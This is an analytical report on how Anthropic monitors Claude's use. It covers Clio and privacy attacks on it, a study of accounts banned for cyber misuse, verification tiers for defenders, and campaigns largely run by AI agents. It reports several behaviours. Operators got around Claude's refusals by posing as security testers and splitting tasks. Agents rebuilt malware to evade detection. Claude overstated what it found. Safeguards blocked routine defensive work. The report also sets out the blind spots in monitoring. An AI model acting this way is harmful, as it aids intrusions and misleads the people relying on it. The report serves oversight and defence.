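People tell Claude about their illnesses, debts and business plans, and some will object to a company analyzing those conversations with software, even if no employee reads them. Tamkin and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that Clio might fail to remove identifying details or might expose a small community without naming its members. Someone could also use a similar system for surveillance.

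Anthropic replies that it limits who can use Clio, and that Clio works with summaries where it can and does not support analysis by location. Anthropic also chose to publish the system instead of running it quietly, and changed it after consulting civil society groups. These are good policies, but users have to trust Anthropic to keep to them. Outsiders can more easily test whether Clio's results expose anyone than whether Anthropic is following its policies.

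In Anthropic's own test, a model that rates text for privacy found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. The model was 98% accurate on a separate set of 1,237 examples. The test did not include deliberate attempts to make Clio leak private information.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried this in *CLIOPATRA*. They built their own copy of Clio and fed it real conversations from the public WildChat collection, plus an invented medical conversation as the target. A simulated attacker, who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, planted further conversations designed to make the system reveal the illness. With about 1,000 conversations and Claude models, an attacker who answered only when sure named an illness for 17% of targets and was right every time. Guessing from the known facts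 alone was right less than a quarter of the time for the same patients. With Qwen models, the attack worked on about 65% of targets. The attack became much harder as the data grew, but with 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it still worked on 2% of targets with Claude models.

The researchers told Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and described fixes it was exploring. In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of an audit by a group at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credit to examine the clusters from that year's outside studies. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

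Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the attacker would not know a study's dates or questions in advance and enough of the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected. If a study sampled 250,000 of the 250 million conversations users had during its dates, each conversation would have a one in 1,000 chance of selection. An attacker who needed about 50 planted conversations in the sample would have to plant about 50,000, and the victim's conversation would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of being included.

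For studies of this kind, Anthropic has the stronger argument about any particular victim. But Annamalai and colleagues are right that an audit should include the stronger attacker, especially since an outside researcher, or a friend of one, might know a study's design in advance. One of the three researchers works at Google Research, which develops competing systems. They say they chose Clio because it was the only system of its kind with strong privacy claims and enough documentation to test. Companies that publish less about their tools avoid such scrutiny.

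### Why the minimum cluster size hides rare threats

After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. This protects privacy but makes rare threats harder to find, because a threat involving fewer users than the minimum can't form its own cluster.

Suppose a study samples n conversations and reports only clusters with at least m. If a kind of misuse makes up a share p of all conversations, it will appear about n × p times in the sample. It normally needs to appear at least m times to form a reportable cluster, so the rarest misuse the study can report has a share of about m/n. Anthropic does not publish m. If it were 50, a study of 250,000 conversations could report misuse that occurs once in 5,000 conversations. Raising m to 500 would move the limit to once in 500. An attack that occurs once in a million conversations would appear in the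 sample 0.25 times on average, and the study would need 50 million conversations to collect 50 cases. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that all the cases land in one cluster with nothing else in it.

The minimum applies to accounts as well as conversations. If the man with the water pumps asks 200 times from one account, Clio still drops his cluster because it contains only one account. It keeps the shed spammers' cluster because they use hundreds of accounts. The research version of Clio is therefore good at finding large, clumsy operations but bad at finding a lone expert, who may be far more dangerous. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

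In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) measured the trade-off using 3,000 invented conversations, many of them planted with fake contact details and other unique phrases. His system was much simpler than Clio, and its summaries quoted examples from the conversations. It leaked planted text in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and filtering out contact details and similar strings stopped every leak he measured, but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 lost clusters were the smallest, where a new kind of attack would first appear.

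Google researchers have tried to replace Clio's layers of precautions with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. *Urania* (2025) was an early system of this kind, and Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, describe a newer one. The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one conversation. For any set S of possible reports, it requires that

P(the report on D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the report on D′ is in S) + δ

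where ε and δ are small numbers that the analyst chooses. In words, adding or removing one person's conversation can hardly change what the report is likely to contain. Take ε = 1 and ignore δ. If the chance of a report that mentions attacks on water pumps is 1% without the man's conversation, it can be at most 2.7% with it. The guarantee protects him exactly as well as it protects a patient. With five such conversations the factor rises from e to e^5, or about 148, and the guarantee no longer stops the pattern from showing.

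SHIP is partly an attempt to recover some of the lost detail. The analyst starts with a list of questions, and the system determines which attributes it needs to answer them. It then looks for categories in the data and discards those too small to pass a privacy threshold. A model uses its general knowledge to generate categories that may have been lost, and the system sorts the conversations again. It then produces an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real data. On WildChat, SHIP's accuracy on questions with a definite answer was 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method. A model might well generate "attacks on water systems" as a category, but the privacy guarantee still prevents the analyst from learning whether it contains one case or none.

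According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT instead sorted conversations into predefined categories, without a formal privacy guarantee. Predefined categories make familiar uses easier to count, but they cannot reveal harms that fall outside them.

Anthropic deals with the conflict by running a second version of Clio for safety work, without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that a small number of authorised staff can link this version's results to individual accounts. They can also read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged. The promise that nobody reads the conversations therefore applies only to research. The safety version could show staff the pump request if k-means happened to put it in its own cluster. But the request could just as easily be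 grouped with the questions about industrial equipment again, so a classifier that looks for attacks on infrastructure is a better way to catch this man.

### Conversations that never enter the sample

Clio can analyse only data that Anthropic keeps. Tamkin and colleagues' published results exclude business customers, as the 2026 outside studies did. Clio's safety version also covers some customer traffic through Anthropic's programming interface, but it excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with Zero Retention agreements.

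The software firm in the clinic example might want such an agreement, since its agent handles medical data. Its conversations would then never enter a cluster. When the foreign server address turned up on another clinic's firewall, investigators at Anthropic would have no old requests to search for it. A filter could still block an obviously harmful request as it arrived, but nobody could search past requests for a pattern that became clear only later. The agreement protects the patients' confidentiality, but it leaves the firm's own logs as the main record of what the agent did. Agents with access to sensitive systems are likely to belong to customers who ask for these terms.

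Attackers can also split their work between AI models from different companies. If someone plans an attack with Claude and writes the code with another developer's model, Clio can analyze only the planning conversations.

### Outside researchers and the problem of checking

The studies by Stanford, Oxford and METR let outside researchers put their own questions to Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the results depend heavily on how a question is worded, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a category. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, because each new set of results needed a privacy review. They practised on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced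 misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had spoiled the answers.

A researcher studying attacks would have an even harder time, because they couldn't tell whether the conversations in a cluster called "Develop malware" came from criminals, students on a security course, or programmers whose harmless work Claude had described too harshly. Anthropic wants to expand the programme and has invited applications, but it found the pilot slow and expensive and is still working out how many studies it can support.

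Outsiders could do part of this with a version of Mehta's method. With Anthropic's permission, they could add invented attack conversations to a sample in groups of 10, 50 and 200, each conversation from a different account, and see which groups appear in the results. This would measure how common an attack has to be before Clio reports it. Anthropic might reasonably refuse to publish the answer, for the same reason it keeps the number of clusters secret.

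## A study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

A cluster of similar requests can show that people ask Claude for malware, but seeing what one attacker did from beginning to end requires following a single account through all its conversations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports what Anthropic learned from 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks.

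Anthropic found the accounts through its automated safeguards and its Threat Intelligence team's investigations. It banned other accounts during the year, but the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to show which methods the attacker had used. They don't report how many they left out.

### From an account to a list of techniques

The researchers described the attacks using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups these methods into tactics, each of which is an attacker's aim, such as getting into a network or stealing data. Each tactic contains techniques for achieving that aim, and many techniques have sub-techniques. Every technique has an ID number, so different security teams can tell when they are describing the same one.

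Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the methods mentioned in the summary, and matched them to techniques in version 18 of ATT&CK. For the man who misused the clinics' support agent, the summary might read, "The user listed the servers on a network, tried old passwords on them, and copied a database to a machine abroad." This would give one technique for exploring a network, one for guessing passwords and one for stealing data. If the summary had left out the passwords, Anthropic would not have counted the technique for guessing them.

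The 832 accounts produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics. An observation does not mean that anyone was hurt. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual review of data breaches that includes an earlier version of this analysis, notes that the data cover both people who had Claude write code for a technique and people who had Claude carry it out.

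### How the ARiES score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score or ARiES. It is the sum of three signals:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers the attacker's intent and skill, any intelligence about them, and their efforts to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill, based on the attacker's prompts and use of tools.
- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35 points, measures how far the model could enable the harm. It concerns Claude's abilities, not weaknesses in the victim's network. Claude Code, which is Anthropic's coding agent, and the programming interface earn the most points because they can automate actions.
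- Impact, worth up to 30 points, covers actual or possible consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

The total places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

Security teams traditionally multiply scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Suppose a student experimenting with a coding agent ends up with a working worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Nobody knows whether he means harm, so he gets 0 of 35 points for threat, along with 30 of 35 for vulnerability and 24 of 30 for impact. If the company multiplies these as fractions, it gets 0 × 0.86 × 0.80 = 0, and nobody looks at his account. If it adds the points, he scores 54 out of 100.

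An extortionist with 20 points for threat, 20 for vulnerability and 14 for impact would also score 54, although he is looking for a victim and the student isn't. Multiplying the points instead would give the extortionist about 15 out of 100 and the student zero. The added score therefore can't predict whether an attack will happen or succeed. Guru and colleagues accept this and describe the scores as a measure of how concerning a case is.

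Addition makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate first, since a worm is worth investigating whoever wrote it. It is less suitable for measuring how dangerous attackers have become, which is what the study uses it for in its headline result.

### What the attackers used Claude for

Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing capabilities, and 560 of these wrote malware. Nearly two thirds of the accounts used Claude to disguise files or code so that security software would not recognise them, and 55% used it to bypass or disable such software. Over half used it to collect data from computers they had broken into.

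Far fewer accounts (54, or 6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others after a break-in. Attacks on cloud systems and on Active Directory, the Microsoft software that manages logins in many offices, were also less common than their importance in real intrusions would suggest.

The accounts that did use Claude inside networks tended to score highest. Those that used it for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as strong a marker of a high score. Stealing stored passwords from an operating system was three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. Part of this pattern may come from the scoring method, which gives points for impact, because someone who is already moving through a victim's network has usually had some impact.

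Two traditional warning signs, an account's technical skill and the number of techniques it used, were poor predictors of its score. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 for skill, after removing skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself, and 0.27 for the number of techniques. Squaring these figures shows that each sign accounts for less than 8% of the variation in scores. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

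Anthropic attributes the weak correlation to Claude supplying the skill an attacker lacks. That is plausible, especially since the least skilled attackers used almost as many techniques as the experts. But Claude also graded the attackers' skill, and frequent grading errors would make the correlation weak even if skill mattered a lot.

The interface also made no measurable difference to the scores. Four fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, but people who used only the chat window scored about the same as people who used only coding tools. This is a little surprising, because the score gives extra points for coding tools. The chat users presumably got more points on other criteria.

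### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. They also found that account discovery, finding out what user accounts exist on a network, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of capabilities fell by 12%.

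The rise in the share of accounts rated "medium risk or above" is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly all of it must be a shift from low to medium. In Verizon's version of the data, which covers 793 accounts and stops a month earlier, less than 1% of accounts were rated high or critical. The share can also jump when scores have barely changed. If the medium tier started at 45 points and a quarter of accounts scored 43 or 44, two extra points for everyone would move that whole quarter into the medium tier.

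Better detection alone could produce the rise, and the researchers accept that it may have contributed. Suppose that 400 low-risk and 400 medium-risk attackers use a model in each half-year. In the first half, the company catches 200 of the low-risk attackers and 100 of the medium-risk ones, so a third of its bans are medium-risk. It then builds a classifier that is good at spotting attackers inside a victim's network. In the second half, it catches 200 low-risk attackers and 250 medium-risk ones, so the medium-risk share rises to 56%. In this invented example, the share rises almost as much as it did in the study, even though the attackers haven't changed.

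The researchers report that more attackers were asking for help with work inside networks. The increase may not mean that attackers changed their behavior, because a classifier that catches more of these attackers will also turn up more of their requests.

The selection of well-documented accounts is a bigger problem for some of the other results. An account leaves more detail if it is active for longer, or if it uses a coding agent whose commands and results all pass through Anthropic's machines. This may partly explain the large share of Claude Code users. Selection would explain the rise only if it had changed during the year, for example because Anthropic's records became fuller and so contained more evidence of serious acts. But fuller records should also contain more techniques per account, and the median was 16 in both halves, which is some evidence against this explanation.

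A growing user base is a problem for the study's claim that the number of attackers using AI is rising. If a company bans 300 attackers among 10 million users in one half-year and 500 among 20 million in the next, bans have risen by two thirds but the rate has fallen from 30 per million to 25. Growth alone would not change the proportion of attackers at medium risk, but that proportion could change if the new users differed from existing ones, perhaps because a new coding tool had attracted them.

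The missing denominator is the number of active accounts in each half-year. Readers would also need the total number of accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse to see what share the 832 represent. Anthropic could publish both figures, but nobody knows how many attackers it failed to catch.

Anthropic's control of the scoring makes the rise even harder to interpret. The vulnerability signal depends on what Claude can do, and Claude improved during the year, so the same request from the same criminal might have scored higher in February 2026 than in May 2025. That would be a real increase in risk, but it would come from changes to Claude rather than a change in who was using it. Claude and Anthropic's classifiers also supply part of the score. A fairer test, which only Anthropic could arrange, would have outside reviewers score a random mix of accounts from both halves without seeing the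 dates.

The missing attackers may also differ from the ones Anthropic caught. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a review of the study by the law firm's cybersecurity team, concludes that the data probably understate what the best attackers are doing, since they may avoid Claude. Phishing may have fallen in the data for a similar reason, because attackers moved it to a cheaper model that writes good enough emails. The review instead takes the fall as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious uses.

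Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports further cases up to August 2026 and says that an attacker's sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind an operation. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they can't show how common such attackers are either.

The study is good evidence that attackers have used Claude at every stage of an attack, since a few well-documented cases from each stage would be enough to show this. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly attackers as a group are becoming more dangerous.

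### Comparing the bans with real break-ins

Verizon has a large collection of break-ins reported from the victims' side, which Anthropic lacks. Verizon compared this collection with Anthropic's data to see whether attackers' use of AI had a detectable effect on the break-ins.

Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods for getting into a network in Anthropic's data, but its share of break-ins in Verizon's data has barely moved in several years. AI may improve an attacker's English without making victims any more likely to click. Verizon notes that its data exclude fraud against individuals, where better writing might matter more.

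Another 32% of the AI-assisted methods involved exploiting software flaws. Attackers did use this route more often, getting in through flaws in 31% of breaches in the 2026 report, up from 20% a year earlier. Verizon finds the match concerning, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because companies that are slow to install patches would be exposed to attackers with or without AI.

Verizon also tested whether Claude was giving attackers access to unusual methods. For each technique in Anthropic's data, it counted how many of the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue already used that technique. The median was 55, and less than 2.5% of the techniques were used by at most one of them. Verizon concludes that AI is mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect, so companies need to react faster but don't yet need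 to reinvent their defences.

Mishcon de Reya sounds more worried, and recommends replacing security software that relies on recognising known malware. The two positions can be reconciled, because a program that Claude has just written can still use a technique from 2015. Software that compares files with a list of known malware will miss the new program, but software that watches for suspicious behaviour has a reasonable chance of catching it.

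### Why a flag is only the start of an investigation

Attackers are rare among a model's users, and this makes even a good classifier wrong most of the time. In an invented example, a company has one million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest users:

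share of flags that are right = 90 / (90 + 999,900 × 0.001) ≈ 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%

If the company banned every flagged account, it would ban about eleven honest customers for each attacker. Even if the classifier caught 99 of the 100 attackers, the share of correct flags would rise only to 9%. Cutting false alarms would help much more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest users, nearly half of the flags would be correct.

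The classifier is still useful because it narrows a million accounts to about 1,090. At half an hour per account, one investigator could read all of them in 14 weeks. The investigator can also use evidence that isn't available to a filter that checks one request at a time. For example, someone who asked for a program that steals passwords may ask the next day how to search a particular company's mail.

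The need for this work also affects studies of banned accounts. If investigators start with the accounts whose flags look most serious, those accounts will have the fullest records, and an attacker whose requests look routine may never be examined closely. Ten of the 100 attackers in the example never reach the investigators.

### Blocking requests and verifying defenders

Anthropic says the study changed how it looks for attackers. It updated its classifiers to find the kinds of account that scored highest, and extended its probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity. It is also developing signals for behaviour that ATT&CK does not describe well, such as an agent carrying out many steps of an attack by itself. On its most capable models, it now blocks some requests as they arrive, including requests to develop ransomware or to copy out large amounts of stolen data.

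Blocking avoids the delay of an investigation, but it makes false alarms more of a nuisance because nobody checks a request before the system refuses it. Many of the people affected are defenders. In tests by Mishcon de Reya's team, the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model blocked routine security work that would not have helped an attacker.

Anthropic's remedy is its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards for security professionals who prove who they are and what they do. AppSec Santa (2026) dates the programme's launch to mid-April 2026. In the article, a researcher describes how Claude blocked their work one morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. The article also reports that OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders about two weeks after the programme's launch.

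The programme began with a single level of access. In August 2026, Anthropic announced an expansion in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, and since October it has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals |
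| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a network to test it, writing exploits | Organisations only, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users |

Extortion, mass destruction of data, and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain banned in every tier. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier.

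Suppose one of the clinics hires a small firm to test its network after the theft. To get Red Team Access without a recognised accreditation, the firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, run background checks, and show a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. This access only lets the firm test its own systems. To test the clinic's, it needs a separate approval, under which the clinic receives a finished report but never uses the model. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews.

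Verification lowers the base rate of attackers from the earlier example. If only one in 100,000 verified users is an attacker, instead of one in 10,000 users overall, Anthropic can let verified users do more at the same risk. But a verified account becomes worth stealing, which is a good reason for the programme's security rules. Members must replace their access keys at least every seven days and, from 15 December 2026, can no longer use long-lived keys even in the lowest tier.

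Anthropic also normally keeps members' data to monitor them for misuse. But organisations that are already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without leaving any records. This creates the same blind spot as the Zero Retention agreements.

The system still favours established organisations. An independent researcher can get Defense Access within days but can't apply for the tier that permits writing exploits, however good their record. Anthropic warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked.

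### What ATT&CK could not record

All 13,873 observations fitted an existing category in ATT&CK. This doesn't rule out new techniques, because Anthropic built its data by looking for ATT&CK techniques. As Verizon points out, a "rare" technique in the data is one that few known tools use, and a completely new one could not have appeared.

The larger gap is that ATT&CK doesn't capture how an attacker combines techniques. Imagine two attackers who each search a network, steal a password and copy a database. One types every command himself over three nights, while the other gives an agent the company's name and leaves it to do the work. ATT&CK would list the same three techniques for both, although the second attacker could target twenty companies at once. The study's highest-scoring actor, a state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100 but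 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used.

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that span the existing tactics and show when an AI agent chose the next step. Anthropic said in June that it was discussing this with MITRE. MITRE had already begun to cover AI by then. Version 19 of its catalogue, from April 2026, added techniques for querying public AI services and for generating content, according to Hermes Codex, a personal website. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) introduces version 20, with more AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Its list of contributors does not name Anthropic, so it is hard to tell how much the discussions influenced version 20.

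Version 19 also makes the study harder to repeat. It split defence evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Defence evasion was the most common tactic in Anthropic's data, appearing in 84.4% of the accounts. Anyone who wants to compare the attackers of 2027 with these 832 will first have to reclassify the old accounts, and only Anthropic has the records to do that.

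## Intrusions run largely by AI agents: GTG-1002 and its successors

GTG-1002, the group with the maximum risk score in Anthropic's study of banned accounts, used mostly familiar hacking techniques but stood out because it left most of the work to AI agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025) calls the group's campaign the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention.

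Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and believes with high confidence that the attackers were working for the Chinese state. They had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. Over ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted the authorities and some of the organisations affected. The public heard about the campaign two months after Anthropic first detected it.

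### How people and agents divided the work

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. A person began by entering a target. The agents explored its systems, looked for weaknesses and reported what they found, and a person decided whether to break in. Once inside, the agents collected passwords and worked out which systems each one opened, but a person had to approve their use on the most sensitive systems. The agents then searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service, and a person chose what to take. The agents also documented everything, which apparently let the group pass its access on to other teams.

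Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign and that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes.

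Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by claiming to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Each task also looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

Claude's errors slowed the attackers down. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but doesn't report how often the errors occurred or how much time they wasted. Checking may since have become easier, at least for passwords and keys, which a program can test by trying them. Criminals whom Anthropic investigated in 2026 tested stolen keys in batches before using or selling them.

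Building the framework also took a lot of human work. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, calls building it the hardest part of the system. Anthropic based its figure of 80 to 90% on the pace, volume and pattern of the group's activity, which are poor evidence of how many hours went into preparation.

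This matters a lot for a campaign with only 30 targets. Suppose people spent 400 hours building the framework, and each target then needed work that would take a person ten hours, with agents doing nine hours' worth. With 30 targets, people would have done 430 of the 700 hours, or 61%. With 1,000 targets, their share would fall to 13%. An attacker who downloads a finished framework avoids most of the building time, and Anthropic reported in September 2026 that several groups had done so.

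### The dispute over evidence

Security researchers quickly complained that the November report gave defenders nothing they could use. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise and that existing products could detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist known as djnn, who objected that Anthropic had not named the attackers' tools or explained how a response team could recognise an AI agent in its network. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published a report, with indicators, on another suspected Chinese group that it believed was using language models. Volexity could not see the group's conversations with a model, so it inferred the use of AI from the speed and variety of the group's campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions.

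Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That would have helped large companies and the customers they protect. But a small clinic that manages its own firewall has no such agreement, and would have learned from the report only that such attacks happen.

Private sharing also did not address the concerns of Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the results were. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its online summary, which had claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says thousands of requests, often several per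 second. The error matters because Anthropic's report uses the attack's speed as proof that the agents worked autonomously.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic does stand to gain from such a story, but we can't tell from that whether the story is true.

The attribution to China is also hard to assess. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and a nine-to-six working day with weekends off. He said there was further evidence he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose developer was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. SC Media noted that no government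 intelligence agency had yet publicly corroborated the attribution. It also calculated that success against a "handful" of 30 targets was a rate of roughly 10 to 17%, which could reflect good defences or the limits of the agents.

Later evidence has only partly settled the dispute. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), a security company's review of the first half of the year, describes a case in which an AI agent did its own reconnaissance and moved through the victim's network. This makes it more believable that GTG-1002 worked as Anthropic described, but doesn't confirm the 80 to 90% figure or the link to China. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) also covered the GTG-1002 campaign in a March review, but it relayed Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

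Anthropic has since changed its practice, and its September 2026 report includes indicators, such as the network addresses attackers operated from, for several cases.

### The September 2026 report

That report came out on 10 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Besides hacking, these involved covert political campaigns, spying on people, fraud, the design of conventional weapons, suspicious biological research, and the distillation of Claude's answers. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models in only one of these operations, a distillation case.

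Anthropic describes the cases as its most notable and novel, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Its statement that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations therefore applies only to these cases, and most criminals who use Claude may still use it for simple tasks such as fixing a script.

### GTG-20006 and malware that rebuilds itself

Anthropic gives the label GTG, for Generative Threat Group, to actors it has seen abusing AI. GTG-20006 is an espionage actor with at least one Russian-speaking operator, who uses the name "JackPoterz". Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026).

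Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, mostly government ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The count includes organisations that appeared in the actor's plans and reconnaissance as well as those it attacked. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* overstates this by saying the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. The outlet's article on GTG-1002 similarly reported about 30 targets as at least 30 breaches.

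The actor broke into some of its targets. It stole mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days taking the system apart and learned who supplied the parts and what product the company was about to announce.

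Espionage groups traditionally use a set of tools until security companies learn to recognise it, and then have to build another. GTG-20006 automated this cycle. Its agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. People still chose the targets, but otherwise they mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", a capable attacker can now get past a new detection faster than defenders can produce and install one.

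This makes the indicators that critics asked for in 2025 less useful. A file fingerprint matches one exact version of a program, so it stops working after the next rebuild. A server address stays useful a little longer, and victims can search old logs for it, but GTG-20006 also used agents to acquire new infrastructure. Defenders can do better by blocking the method of attack. For example, the actor tricked people into approving its logins through a sign-in process meant for devices such as televisions. An organisation that doesn't need this process can block it, and the block works however often the actor rebuilds its malware.

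### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates, which it tracks together as GTG-50014. The groups used different tools but worked in much the same way, usually starting from a password or key that someone had exposed. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for keys that developers had left inside.

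These operators often gave Claude a general goal, such as getting data out of a company's systems, and let it work out the details. They didn't always understand the networks they were stealing from. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, for more than 40 companies. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of this work. In another case, an attacker used one stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

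The affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an energy company, they claimed they could remotely control customers' home electric car chargers. Anthropic reports this only as a claim, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

The affiliates also stole AI access keys, which let a program send requests to a model and charge them to the key's owner. The attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks. During that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service, continued an attack on a non-profit, and worked on a shop for stolen card details that posed as a French police website. The requests appeared under the name of a legitimate customer.

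As in the clinic example, banning the account would also have cut off an honest customer. That customer might have noticed the attack before Anthropic did, but only if somebody was checking its bill, which would have gone up. Anthropic doesn't explain how the three weeks ended. It says the attackers took all the keys from its customers' systems and did not break into Anthropic's own systems.

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the affiliates and worked with authorities, other companies and victims to limit the damage. It doesn't say when it first saw signs of either the affiliates or GTG-20006, so readers can't tell how long the attackers had been active before it acted.

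### Speed, scale and depth compared with what?

In the September report, Anthropic tries to judge uplift by an attack's speed, scale and depth. It doesn't define depth, but the cases suggest it means how far an attacker gets into a target and how much they can do with what they find.

| | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One to four hours of agent work to find and use a flaw | Agents rebuild malware after detection; Anthropic gives no times | About three hours from one token to control of a cloud system |
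| Scale | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins | More than 20 targets, mail from at least eight organisations | Data on about 200 customers of one provider |
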